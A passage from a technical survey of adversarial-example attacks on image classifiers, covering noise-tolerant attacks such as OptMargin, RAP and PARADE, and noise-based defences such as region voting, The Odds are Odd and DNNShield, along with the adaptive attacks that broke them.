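He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, extended the Carlini-Wagner attack to several points at once. Their attack, OptMargin, minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_{i=1}^{20} \max\Big(Z(x'+v_i)_y - \max_{j \neq y} Z(x'+v_i)_j,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $y$ is the correct class and the $v_i$ are small shifts of the image. Nineteen of them are random, mutually perpendicular and equally long, and the last is zero, so that the image itself must also fool the network. He and colleagues set κ to 0. Each copy only has to cross the boundary, and the shifts supply the safety margin. Unlike EOT, OptMargin keeps the same shifts throughout, which makes the optimisation more stable.

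The attack was tested against a classifier that labels 100 randomly disturbed copies of an image and takes the majority label. The table gives the distortion of four untargeted attacks on ordinarily trained networks, as a root-mean-square change per value, and the classifier's accuracy on 100 attacked images. Lower accuracy means that more adversarial examples fooled the classifier.

| Attack | MNIST distortion (0-to-1 scale) | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 distortion (levels of 255) | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
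|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.073 | 95% | 0.82 | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 40 | 0.214 | not tested | 2.86 | not tested |
| One-step gradient sign | 0.219 | 16% | 8.00 | 16% |

On MNIST, the majority vote returned 95% of the κ = 0 examples to the correct class. If the boundary were flat, the vote for an image exactly on it would be close to a coin toss, so this result suggests that the boundary curves around these examples. OptMargin defeated the majority vote with 37% more distortion than the κ = 0 attack on CIFAR-10 and about 2.2 times as much on MNIST. On 450 ImageNet photographs, it roughly doubled the distortion and reduced accuracy from 64% to 16%.

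He and colleagues left the κ = 40 examples out of the survival test because their distortion was high and the attack often failed on adversarially trained networks. On those networks, it succeeded on 28% of MNIST images and 73% of CIFAR-10 images, while OptMargin succeeded on all of them. The results therefore support OptMargin as a way to produce surviving examples with less distortion than κ = 40, but they do not show that its examples survive better, since a margin of 40 logits might well have beaten the majority vote too.

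A smaller κ would have made a fairer comparison. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, raising κ from 0 to 40 added about 0.44 to the L2 distance on the 0-to-1 scale, or roughly 90 logits of margin per unit of distance. OptMargin added about 0.067. If the margin grows linearly with distance, a κ of about 6 would have added the same amount. He et al. note that intermediate values of κ would reduce both distortion and robustness, but they did not test them.

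The linear model predicts OptMargin's extra distortion on CIFAR-10 quite well. Each shift has a root-mean-square size of 8 levels, so its component towards any one flat boundary is typically about 8 levels. The largest of the 19 components averages about 15. An image must therefore lie about 15 levels of L2 distance inside the wrong class for every copy to stay there, and the measured increase in distortion was 17 levels. At this scale the network behaved much like a linear classifier, so a suitable κ should have done nearly as well as the twenty copies.

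The copies also slow the attack. It runs up to four rounds of 1,000 steps, with 20 gradients per step, or at most 80,000 gradients per image. The slowest runs took about eight minutes per image on a single graphics card.

### The worst point nearby

An average can hide a small patch of surroundings where the example fails badly. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, look for that patch directly. Each step of their attack has two parts. The inner part starts from the current image and searches for the nearby change that hurts the attack most, which they call the reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP). The outer part calculates the gradient at the spot the search found, and uses it to improve the image:

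$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \;\; \max_{\|n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_n} \; L(x'+n,\, t)$$

$L$ is the attack's loss for the target class $t$, so the inner maximum is the loss at the point where the target does worst. The method was meant to help examples transfer to other networks. If an example lies in a narrow dip in the loss, the dip may be elsewhere in a slightly different network, leaving the example with a higher loss. An example in a broad basin is more likely to keep a low loss.

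For targeted attacks, Qin and colleagues set both the perturbation limit and the search limit to 16 levels out of 255. The example is therefore never more than 16 levels from the original photograph, so the inner search always covers the original. Because the network labels the original correctly, no example can keep the target label throughout the neighbourhood. The inner search instead guides each step by finding a difficult nearby point to optimise against. In their tests, a wider neighbourhood generally helped, and a search limit of 12 or 16 levels gave satisfactory results in most cases.

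They compared RAP with an EOT attack that averaged ten random resizings and paddings per step. Both attacks started from the same baseline, which already applied one random resizing at each of its 400 steps. The table gives the percentage of images built on ResNet-50 that other networks assigned to the target class.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.9 | 62.8 | 10.9 |
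| Baseline with EOT | 76.9 | 66.9 | 11.2 |
| Baseline with RAP | 78.2 | 72.9 | 28.3 |
| Baseline with EOT and RAP | 86.1 | 79.5 | 32.8 |
| Baseline with RAP from step 100 | 88.5 | 81.5 | 33.2 |

EOT added little, probably because the baseline was already in effect averaging over resizings from step to step. RAP helped most on Inception v3, the network least like ResNet-50. Starting the inner search only after 100 steps improved the results further and, with eight inner steps, cut the gradient calculations per image from 3,600 to 2,800. The baseline needs 400.

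Qin and colleagues measured transfer but not survival under random noise. They did move finished examples along 20 random directions and found that the loss changed less for those built with RAP, as it should if they tolerate noise.

Another way to flatten the objective around the example is to penalise the slope. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) describes RAP alongside a method that subtracts from the objective a multiple of the gradient's length near the example. In a linear classifier, halving the slope doubles the distance to the boundary if the margin stays the same.

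Flatness doesn't help if the target class is behind, however. An image whose target trails by 5 logits will fail under every disturbance, even if its surroundings are very flat. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) identifies the main difficulty as keeping the attack strong at the point while flattening the area around it. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), a follow-up to RAP, proves a bound on how often an example fails to transfer. The bound depends on the difference between the networks as well as on flatness, so the attack computes a separate reverse perturbation for each of several deliberately varied networks.

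### A proof for a whole region

Sampling and searching can both miss a weak spot. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, construct a region of images and prove that the network gives every one of them the target label. The simplest region is a box, which gives each pixel value its own lowest and highest permitted level. Their method, PARADE, builds one as follows:

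1. Run an ordinary attack many times near the photograph, and draw a box around the successful examples. The box usually contains some failures too.
2. Pass the whole box through the network with a verifier, a program that tracks the range of values each neuron can take. The verifier returns a linear function that never exceeds the true logit margin anywhere in the box.
3. If the lowest value of that function in the box is positive, the proof is complete.
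4. If it is negative, shrink the box just enough to remove part of the shortfall, and return to step 2.

Suppose two pixels can each range from 0.4 to 0.8, and the verifier's lower bound on the margin is $2a + b - 1.5$. The lowest value is −0.3, at $a = b = 0.4$. To remove half the shortfall, the method can raise the lower limit of $a$ by 0.075 or that of $b$ by 0.15. It raises the limit of $a$ because that removes less of the box's total width. It removes only half the shortfall before checking again because the verifier's bound is loose on a large box and tightens as the box shrinks, so less cutting may be needed than the old bound implied.

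On a CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 neurons, PARADE found a region for each of the 36 combinations of image and target class that the ordinary attack could reach. It took about two minutes per region, and the median region contained about $10^{573}$ images. A simpler method that shrinks every side of the region equally certified regions for only 26 of the 36 combinations.

The certified region is narrow even though it contains $10^{573}$ images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the region averages about 1.5 levels per value, if the count refers to whole levels from 0 to 255. The starting attacks changed each value by at most about 2 levels, and the certified box lies within that limit. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 typically changes a value by 64 levels, so it would move nearly every image out of the region, where the proof doesn't apply. On MNIST, a small convolutional network had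 a median region of $10^{494}$ images, or about 4 levels per value on average.

For rotation, scaling and similar changes, the region is a box of angles, scales and other settings rather than pixel values. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, PARADE certified all 29 regions for changes combining rotation up to 2.5°, scaling up to 10% and slight shearing, taking about 23 minutes per region.

Dimitrov and colleagues used the same kind of region to test EOT. On an MNIST network, they adapted EOT to find regions of rotation, scaling and shearing in which at least 90% of random samples kept the target label. It found 24 regions, in which an average of 95.5% of samples kept the label, while PARADE had proved 44. They then sampled the corner of each EOT region closest to the unaltered image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half the samples kept the target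 label, including nine corners where none did.

In a three-dimensional region, a corner whose sides are a tenth as long fills only a thousandth of the volume, so an adversarial example can fail everywhere in that corner while the average hardly changes. Random camera angles will almost never fall in the corner, but a defender who can choose the angle could pick one there.

The certified regions also helped against Gaussian noise, although the proofs did not cover it. Dimitrov and colleagues took the middle of each region, adjusted it to meet a distance limit, and measured the randomized-smoothing radius within which the noisy majority vote stays wrong. This radius was two to six times the average for the individual attacks used to build the region. A larger radius means that more noisy copies keep the wrong label, so being surrounded by other adversarial examples seems to help well beyond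 the region that can be certified.

The verifiers do not scale to ImageNet networks, so the method cannot yet handle the photographs used to test most of the other attacks in this section.

### Knowledge, computation and distortion

The approaches differ most in what the attacker has to decide beforehand. The table uses the settings of the published experiments.

| Approach | What the attacker must choose | Computation per image | Distortion |
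|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, gap at the image | distortion limit | at most about 175 gradients | up to the limit |
| Athalye and colleagues | distribution of transformations | 40 views per step for solid objects | grows with the range of transformations |
| Wu and colleagues | noise strength | 100 gradients | up to the limit |
| He and colleagues | size of the shifts | up to 80,000 gradients | 37% above κ = 0 on CIFAR-10 |
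| Qin and colleagues | size of the neighbourhood | 2,800 gradients | up to the limit |
| Dimitrov and colleagues | type of change to certify | about 2 minutes for a small CIFAR-10 network | region within the limit |

The gradient counts are for networks of very different sizes, so they measure the number of calculations but not the time they take. Most of the computation in He and colleagues' attack comes from its search for the shortest distance, not from the 20 copies.

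None of these studies compares how well high-κ and noise-averaging attacks survive noise at equal distortion, so the choice between them has to rest on how they work. For weak, independent pixel noise, a margin at the image may be enough, because networks behave almost linearly over short distances and averaging then selects nearly the same image. Under strong noise, curvature matters, so averaging over noisy copies should do better. For rotation or a change of viewpoint, a wide margin is a poor substitute for EOT. Rotating an image by 20° changes most of its pixels in a coordinated way and can move it very far in a direction that no Gaussian sample would take.

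### Compression and the shape of the perturbation

JPEG compression removes fine detail every time, so its effect does not average out as random noise does. It reduces the margin by an amount that depends on how much of the perturbation is fine detail.

Suppose the target class starts 6 logits behind its strongest rival, and two perturbations each raise its margin by 8 logits, from -6 to 2. In the first, 7 of the 8 logits come from coarse patterns and 1 from fine ones. In the second, 3 come from coarse patterns and 5 from fine ones. Compression then removes 80% of the fine contribution and leaves the coarse contribution unchanged.

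| | Mostly coarse | Mostly fine |
|---|---|---|
| Margin before compression | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Lost to compression | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Margin after compression | 1.2 | −2.0 |
| Margin needed beforehand to break even | 0.67 | 6.0 |

If the network's slope is the same at both images, they survive Gaussian noise equally often, and measuring the margin at each image would not tell them apart. By this arithmetic, the 2022 attack described in the previous section, which confined its changes to fine detail, should need a much wider margin to survive compression.

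EOT can correct for this through the matrix $A$. Suppose the margin rises by 3 per unit of coarse change and by 4 per unit of fine change. An attack that ignores compression follows the steepest direction and gains 5 logits per unit of L2 distance, of which 2.4 remain after compression. Compression reduces the fine slope from 4 to 0.8, and an attack that differentiates through it follows slopes of 3 and 0.8 instead. This attack gains only 3.9 logits per unit on the uncompressed image, but 3.1 remain after compression, about 27% more than with the first attack, so it tolerates compression better.

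Real JPEG compression also rounds numbers. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker needs a smooth approximation of it. The attacks that Evans and colleagues tested in 2026 avoid part of this problem by perturbing the compressed form of the image directly. These attacks outperformed pixel attacks, which fits the idea that distortion is wasted on detail that compression discards.

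An attacker rarely knows which compression to prepare for, because hosting services choose their own settings, as Panebianco and colleagues noted in 2025. EOT would then have to average over a range of qualities and sizes, which would increase the distortion. Averaging over Gaussian noise does not require guessing the compression settings, but its formula contains no $A$, so it does not directly favour coarse patterns. Wu and colleagues' examples still survived JPEG compression better, either because their margins were wider or because the averaged gradients were coarser. The researchers did not measure the frequency content of their perturbations, so their experiment does not show which.

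## Defences that add noise, and how wide margins affect them

If adversarial examples are more fragile than natural images, a defender can add noise to every incoming image, then either classify the noisy copies or measure how much the network's output changes. Both methods worked well against examples close to the decision boundary. Widening the margin defeats some of these defences but makes others more likely to flag adversarial examples.

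### Voting over noisy copies

Cao and Gong's region-based classification (2017) samples random points around an image and returns the label that most of them receive. An attacker needs only a small margin to beat this vote. If the boundary is flat and an example lies a quarter of the noise's standard deviation past it, noise moves 40% of the copies back to the original class, but the target class still wins a vote of 100 copies about 97% of the time. The vote can restore the original label only if noise moves most of the copies out of the target class, which requires several nearby boundaries or one that bends around the example.

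Minimum-distance examples on MNIST evidently met that condition, since a majority vote corrected nearly all of them in He, Li and Song's experiments. The vote failed against their OptMargin attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, cite He, Li and Song's work as having broken region-based classification.

### How far the margin falls under noise

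Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann had a subtler idea in *The Odds are Odd*. Since noise seldom restores the correct label, they used it as a probe and looked at what it does to the logits. Let $y$ be the class the network predicts, $j$ any other class and $m_j = z_y - z_j$ the predicted class's margin over $j$. Their statistic is the average drop in that margin when the defender adds noise ε:

$$\Delta_j(x) = m_j(x) - E_\varepsilon\big[m_j(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

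Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the test standardises the drop in the predicted class's lead over each other class, using the mean and standard deviation of that pair's drop over natural training images. It flags an image if the standardised drop for any class exceeds a threshold, set to give false alarms on about 1% of natural images. The test's estimate of the true label is the class whose standardised drop exceeds its threshold by the most.

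The statistic responds to curvature, since in a linear classifier the average drop is zero for every image, however close the boundary is. In the earlier curved example, the drop is 1.92. Distance alone could not have revealed the adversarial examples, because on average they were slightly farther from the nearest boundary than natural images.

Small or moderate noise usually raised the probability of the original class faster than that of any other class. Averaged over random directions, the network's predictions showed each adversarial example inside a narrow cone surrounded by the original class. This is plausible because, on CIFAR-10, an adversarial example was only about 8% as far from its original photograph as from the nearest other image.

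Their standard attack was PGD with a limit of 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10. They also ran a defence-aware attack that averaged its loss over 100 noisy copies, as in EOT. The table gives the share of adversarial examples the test detected, with the false alarm rate on clean images in brackets.

| CIFAR-10 network | Standard attack | Attack averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 99.1% (0.2%) | 71.4% (4.5%) |
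| Seven-layer network | 95.0% (0.8%) | 75.5% (2.8%) |
| Four-layer network | 93.8% (1.4%) | 81.3% (4.1%) |

The test detected at least 99.6% of the standard attack's examples on five ImageNet networks. Another classifier trained on the same statistics restored most of the correct labels. On the wide ResNet, it reached 92.7% accuracy on attacked images and 96.0% on clean ones. The test also detected 91.6% of examples from the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, though false alarms rose to 4.8%.

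### Why the test failed

Tramèr and colleagues found the weakness by splitting the statistic into the margin without noise and the average margin with noise. An image passes if the two are close, and an adversarial example can fail in opposite ways. The invented numbers below assume the test flags any drop above 5 logits.

| Image | Margin without noise | Average margin with noise | Drop | Result |
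|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photograph | 12 | 9 | 3 | passes |
| Minimum-distance example | 0.1 | −8 | 8.1 | flagged |
| High-margin example | 40 | 15 | 25 | flagged |
| Example with natural-looking logits | 12 | 9 | 3 | passes |

The high-margin example keeps its label under noise more securely than the natural photograph does, but its margin drops the most when noise is added. A standard PGD attack produces examples like this because it keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps. Averaging over noise raises the noisy margin but doesn't limit the margin without noise, which is why the designers' defence-aware attack still set off the test on most images.

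Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective from maximising the target class's lead to matching the logits of a natural photograph from another class. On CIFAR-10, with the same limit of 8 levels and the designers' code, the attack fooled the classifier every time, and the test detected 17% of the examples. A version of the test with ten kinds of noise detected 10%, since it needed more lenient thresholds to keep false alarms down. When the attack also averaged the matching objective over noisy copies, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false alarm rate on natural images.

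In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) describe a similar attack, which they developed independently and call logit mimicry. They average the logits of each class's natural images, once with noise and once without, and steer the adversarial example towards both averages for the target class. They compared it with two attacks that used the Carlini-Wagner loss with κ = 50, one of which also averaged over ten noisy copies. All three were targeted attacks on a ResNet-56, with perturbations limited to 8 levels. The table gives the share of examples that the 2019 test detected when its thresholds allowed 5% false alarms.

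| Noise σ (0-to-1 scale) | κ = 50 | κ = 50, averaged over noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

A wide margin alone therefore did not prevent detection. In the bottom row, noise with σ = 5 turns about nine in ten pixel values fully dark or fully bright, so the noisy copies contain very little of the image and their average logits must be much the same for any input. The statistic is then essentially the margin without noise. The test probably caught 98.6% of the κ = 50 examples at that noise level because their margins were abnormally wide, whether or not they were fragile.

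Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the defence. They trained a small neural network to recognise mimicry examples from their clean and noisy logits, and it detected 62.7% of them at 5% false alarms. An attack designed to fool this detector as well cut the rate to 1.7%. They retrained the detector through 25 rounds of such attacks, after which it detected 83.1% of the mimicry examples but only 2.9% of those from a fresh attack. They conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples, but they tested one ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, which is limited evidence for such a general claim. Tramèr and colleagues note that matching another class's logits is hard on an adversarially trained network, and leave open how well the test would work there.

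### Rejecting images that are too stable

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Hu et al., 2019) describes a detector that runs two checks on every image, one for sensitivity to noise and one for excessive stability. The noise check compares the class probabilities before and after adding Gaussian noise and rejects the image if they change too much. The distance check runs a gradient attack on the image and rejects it if the attack takes too many steps to change the label. An attacker who widens the margin to pass the noise check is therefore more likely to fail the distance check. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the distance check would have stopped the attack that broke region-based classification.

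If the decision boundary is flat, an image passes both the noise check and the distance check when its distance from the boundary falls within a certain band. Suppose the noise has σ = 0.25, the noise check rejects images whose label flips in more than 5% of noisy copies, and the distance check rejects images more than 0.6 from the boundary. The flip rate falls to 5% at a distance of 0.41, so an adversarial example between 0.41 and 0.6 passes both checks. Lowering the upper limit to 0.41 would close the band, but it would also reject every natural image inside it. The defender therefore has to accept the distances at which natural images lie, and an attacker can place adversarial examples there.

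Tramèr and colleagues did so by starting with a high-confidence adversarial example and moving it in a straight line back towards the original photograph until it passed both checks. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the examples. Both results used the perturbation limits that Hu and colleagues chose.

Hu and colleagues tested their defence against an attack designed to evade it, but that attack added together four objectives, and Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one of them dominated the rest. Hu and colleagues' code also used the raw gradient, whereas PGD under an L-infinity limit normally uses only its sign. For cross-entropy, the raw gradient can shrink to 0.00001 or less when the network is confident. At a limit of 0.1, their cross-entropy attack succeeded 8.5% of the time and their margin attack more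 than 32%. The difference is usually a few percentage points.

The distance check had the same omission. It uses the number of steps to estimate distance, but a confident image has small gradients and needs many steps even if the boundary is near. The count therefore depends on saturation as well as distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with the sign included, though they did not test this.

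### Noise that grows with confidence

A fixed amount of noise has to be large enough to disrupt adversarial examples that the model classifies with high confidence, but small enough not to disrupt natural images that it classifies with low confidence. Samavatian and colleagues had this problem when they added errors inside VGG-16's layers. At error rates below 50%, their defence detected very few adversarial examples. At 100%, it detected most of them but also wrongly flagged 80% of natural images.

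The DNNShield defence runs the network once normally, then again with noise added by removing randomly selected weights. It removes more weights when the first prediction was more confident. It then adds up the differences between the two runs' class probabilities, and treats the image as natural if the total is small and adversarial if it is large. If the total falls in between, DNNShield repeats the noisy run up to a fixed limit (four or eight times in the experiments) and accepts the image if the result is still unclear.

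They compared it with feature squeezing, an earlier method that measures how much the network's output differs between an image and simplified versions of it. The table gives detection rates on ImageNet for the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack aimed at the least likely class.

| Network | κ | Feature squeezing | DNNShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 70 | 9% | 96% |
| ResNet-50 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
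| ResNet-50 | 140 | 67% | 98% |

Across all the attacks tested, DNNShield detected 86% of adversarial examples on VGG-16 and 88% on ResNet-50, with false alarms on 6% of natural images. Feature squeezing detected an average of 55% and 79%, with false alarms on 6% and 3%. DNNShield's advantage came mainly from the high-κ examples.

Their theoretical argument for scaling the noise is weaker than these results. They apply the certified radius from randomized smoothing and conclude that confident predictions tolerate more noise, but that radius depends on how often the classifier predicts each label under noise, not on softmax confidence. Their measurements support the scaling better, since confident natural images changed little under heavy noise while confident adversarial ones changed a lot.

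Samavatian and colleagues also attacked DNNShield. Their attack made the adversarial image's class probabilities resemble those of a natural image from the target class, and a weight β set how strongly it favoured this resemblance. At β = 0.01, DNNShield still detected 95% of examples on VGG-16 and 84% on ResNet-50. At β = 0.1, the detection rates fell to 81% and 39%, but the attack fooled the undefended networks on only 58% and 31% of images. Its mean L2 distortion was four to five and a half times as large, with clearly visible artefacts. They also tried averaging over noise, as EOT does, but that attack failed to converge.

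These results are encouraging, but the evidence that DNNShield withstands an informed attacker comes from its designers' own, fairly limited attacks. The matching attack used probabilities, which barely change once the network is nearly certain, so an example could match a confident photograph's probabilities and still have a much wider logit margin. Its objective also included no noisy runs, whereas the attacks that completely defeated *The Odds are Odd* matched the logits both with and without noise. Samavatian and colleagues tried matching and averaging separately but did not report combining them.

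### Random masks, compression and filters

A defender can also try to remove the perturbation before classification, a method called purification that often involves randomness. ME-Net, a 2019 defence, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers' white-box attack left the network with 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues reduced that to 15% by averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions. With adversarial training added, ME-Net had 50% accuracy under the designers' attack and 32% under the averaged one. The 32% is worse than the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone on the same architecture.

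Compression is a related approach. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested it using untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with attackers who could compute or approximate gradients through the compressor. With JPEG compression in front of a ResNet-50, accuracy was 70.3% on clean images and 65.7% under an attack of up to 4 levels that ignored the compression. The strongest attack that took JPEG into account reduced accuracy to 5.2% at 4 levels and 0.2% at 8 levels.

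Räber and colleagues also tested neural networks that compress and reconstruct images. Some are designed only to stay close to the original, while others fill in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, so that the result looks like a real photo. They call this property realism. One compressor, CRDR, has an adjustable level of realism, so they could compare different levels directly. The table gives accuracy under white-box PGD at 4 levels, measured on 5,000 images.

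| Attack steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% |
| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% |

High realism helped at every number of steps. Part of the advantage comes from higher accuracy on clean images, but after 400 steps the high-realism version also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, 31% against 17%. But the paper's main comparison uses only 10 steps, and both versions kept about twice as much accuracy after 10 steps as after 400. Adding the high-realism compressor to 11 classifiers that were already robust lowered each one's accuracy.

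A defence's own gradients can be very misleading, as they were for another compressor, Hyperprior. White-box PGD at 4 levels left accuracy at 78.8%, almost the same as on clean images. Räber and colleagues replaced the compressor's gradients with random numbers and got nearly the same result, so the real gradients had given the attack no useful information. When they used gradients from a separate network trained to imitate the compressor, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

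Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, add Gaussian noise to each image, both during and after training, and then apply a bilateral filter several times. This filter smooths each pixel by averaging it with nearby pixels of similar value, which preserves edges. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinarily trained network, with perturbations limited to about 8 levels.

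| Preprocessing | Clean images | Ordinary iterative attack | Attack averaged over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

Averaging over the noise roughly halved the accuracy of both defences that used noise. In their theory, noise works when the adversarial region is a thin filament, because a random step leaves it, and fails when the region is a large ball around the example. Averaging over noise steers the attack towards these thicker regions. The filter is weak against adversarial examples very close to the natural image, which is why they combined it with noise.

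With adversarial training added, the combination did much better. For one wide ResNet, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of automated attacks, rose from 64.4% to 73.1%. It was 70.9% under a version of AutoAttack that averages over noise. Their largest model reached 74.3%, which they present as 0.6 points above the previous best of 73.7%. That comparison favours the new model, because AutoAttack without averaging underestimates how vulnerable a randomised defence is. With averaging, their model scored 73.0%, slightly below the older model's published figure, but it needed far less training computation.

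Stalder and colleagues suspect that some of the gain against larger perturbations came from the filter hiding useful gradients. When they used an attack designed to get around this, the filter had no notable advantage at those sizes, but it still gave a gain of at least 5.5 points at the standard perturbation limit.

### Testing a defence across the range of margins

Feature squeezing's detection rate can depend heavily on κ. On VGG-16 it catches every example at κ = 10 but misses 91% of them at κ = 70, so a tester who stopped at κ = 10 would have had no warning of the failure. Tests that use only minimum-distance examples are even less informative about such a defence, because those examples have almost no margin for the added noise to overcome, and the tests don't show how the defence handles noise-tolerant examples.

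Testing a defence only on high-margin examples is not enough either. The detection test in *The Odds are Odd* caught over 90% of examples from the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and, at most noise levels, over 98% of those made with κ = 50. It failed on examples with margins in between, whose logits looked like those of natural photographs both with and without noise, so trying only the two extremes would have missed the failure.

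The useful margin also depends on what the defence measures. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a detector that did not use the classifier's confidence, so a larger lead for the target class would have used up perturbation without helping the attack. They therefore required only a small lead and used the rest of the perturbation budget to fool the detector. At a 5% false alarm rate, this cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

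An attack designed for a particular defence can still be a weak test of it. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 published defences, nearly all of which came with an attack designed to evade them, and found stronger attacks on every one. They argue that no automated tool can replace an attack built for the particular defence, and note that AutoAttack cannot be applied directly to defences that detect and reject adversarial examples.
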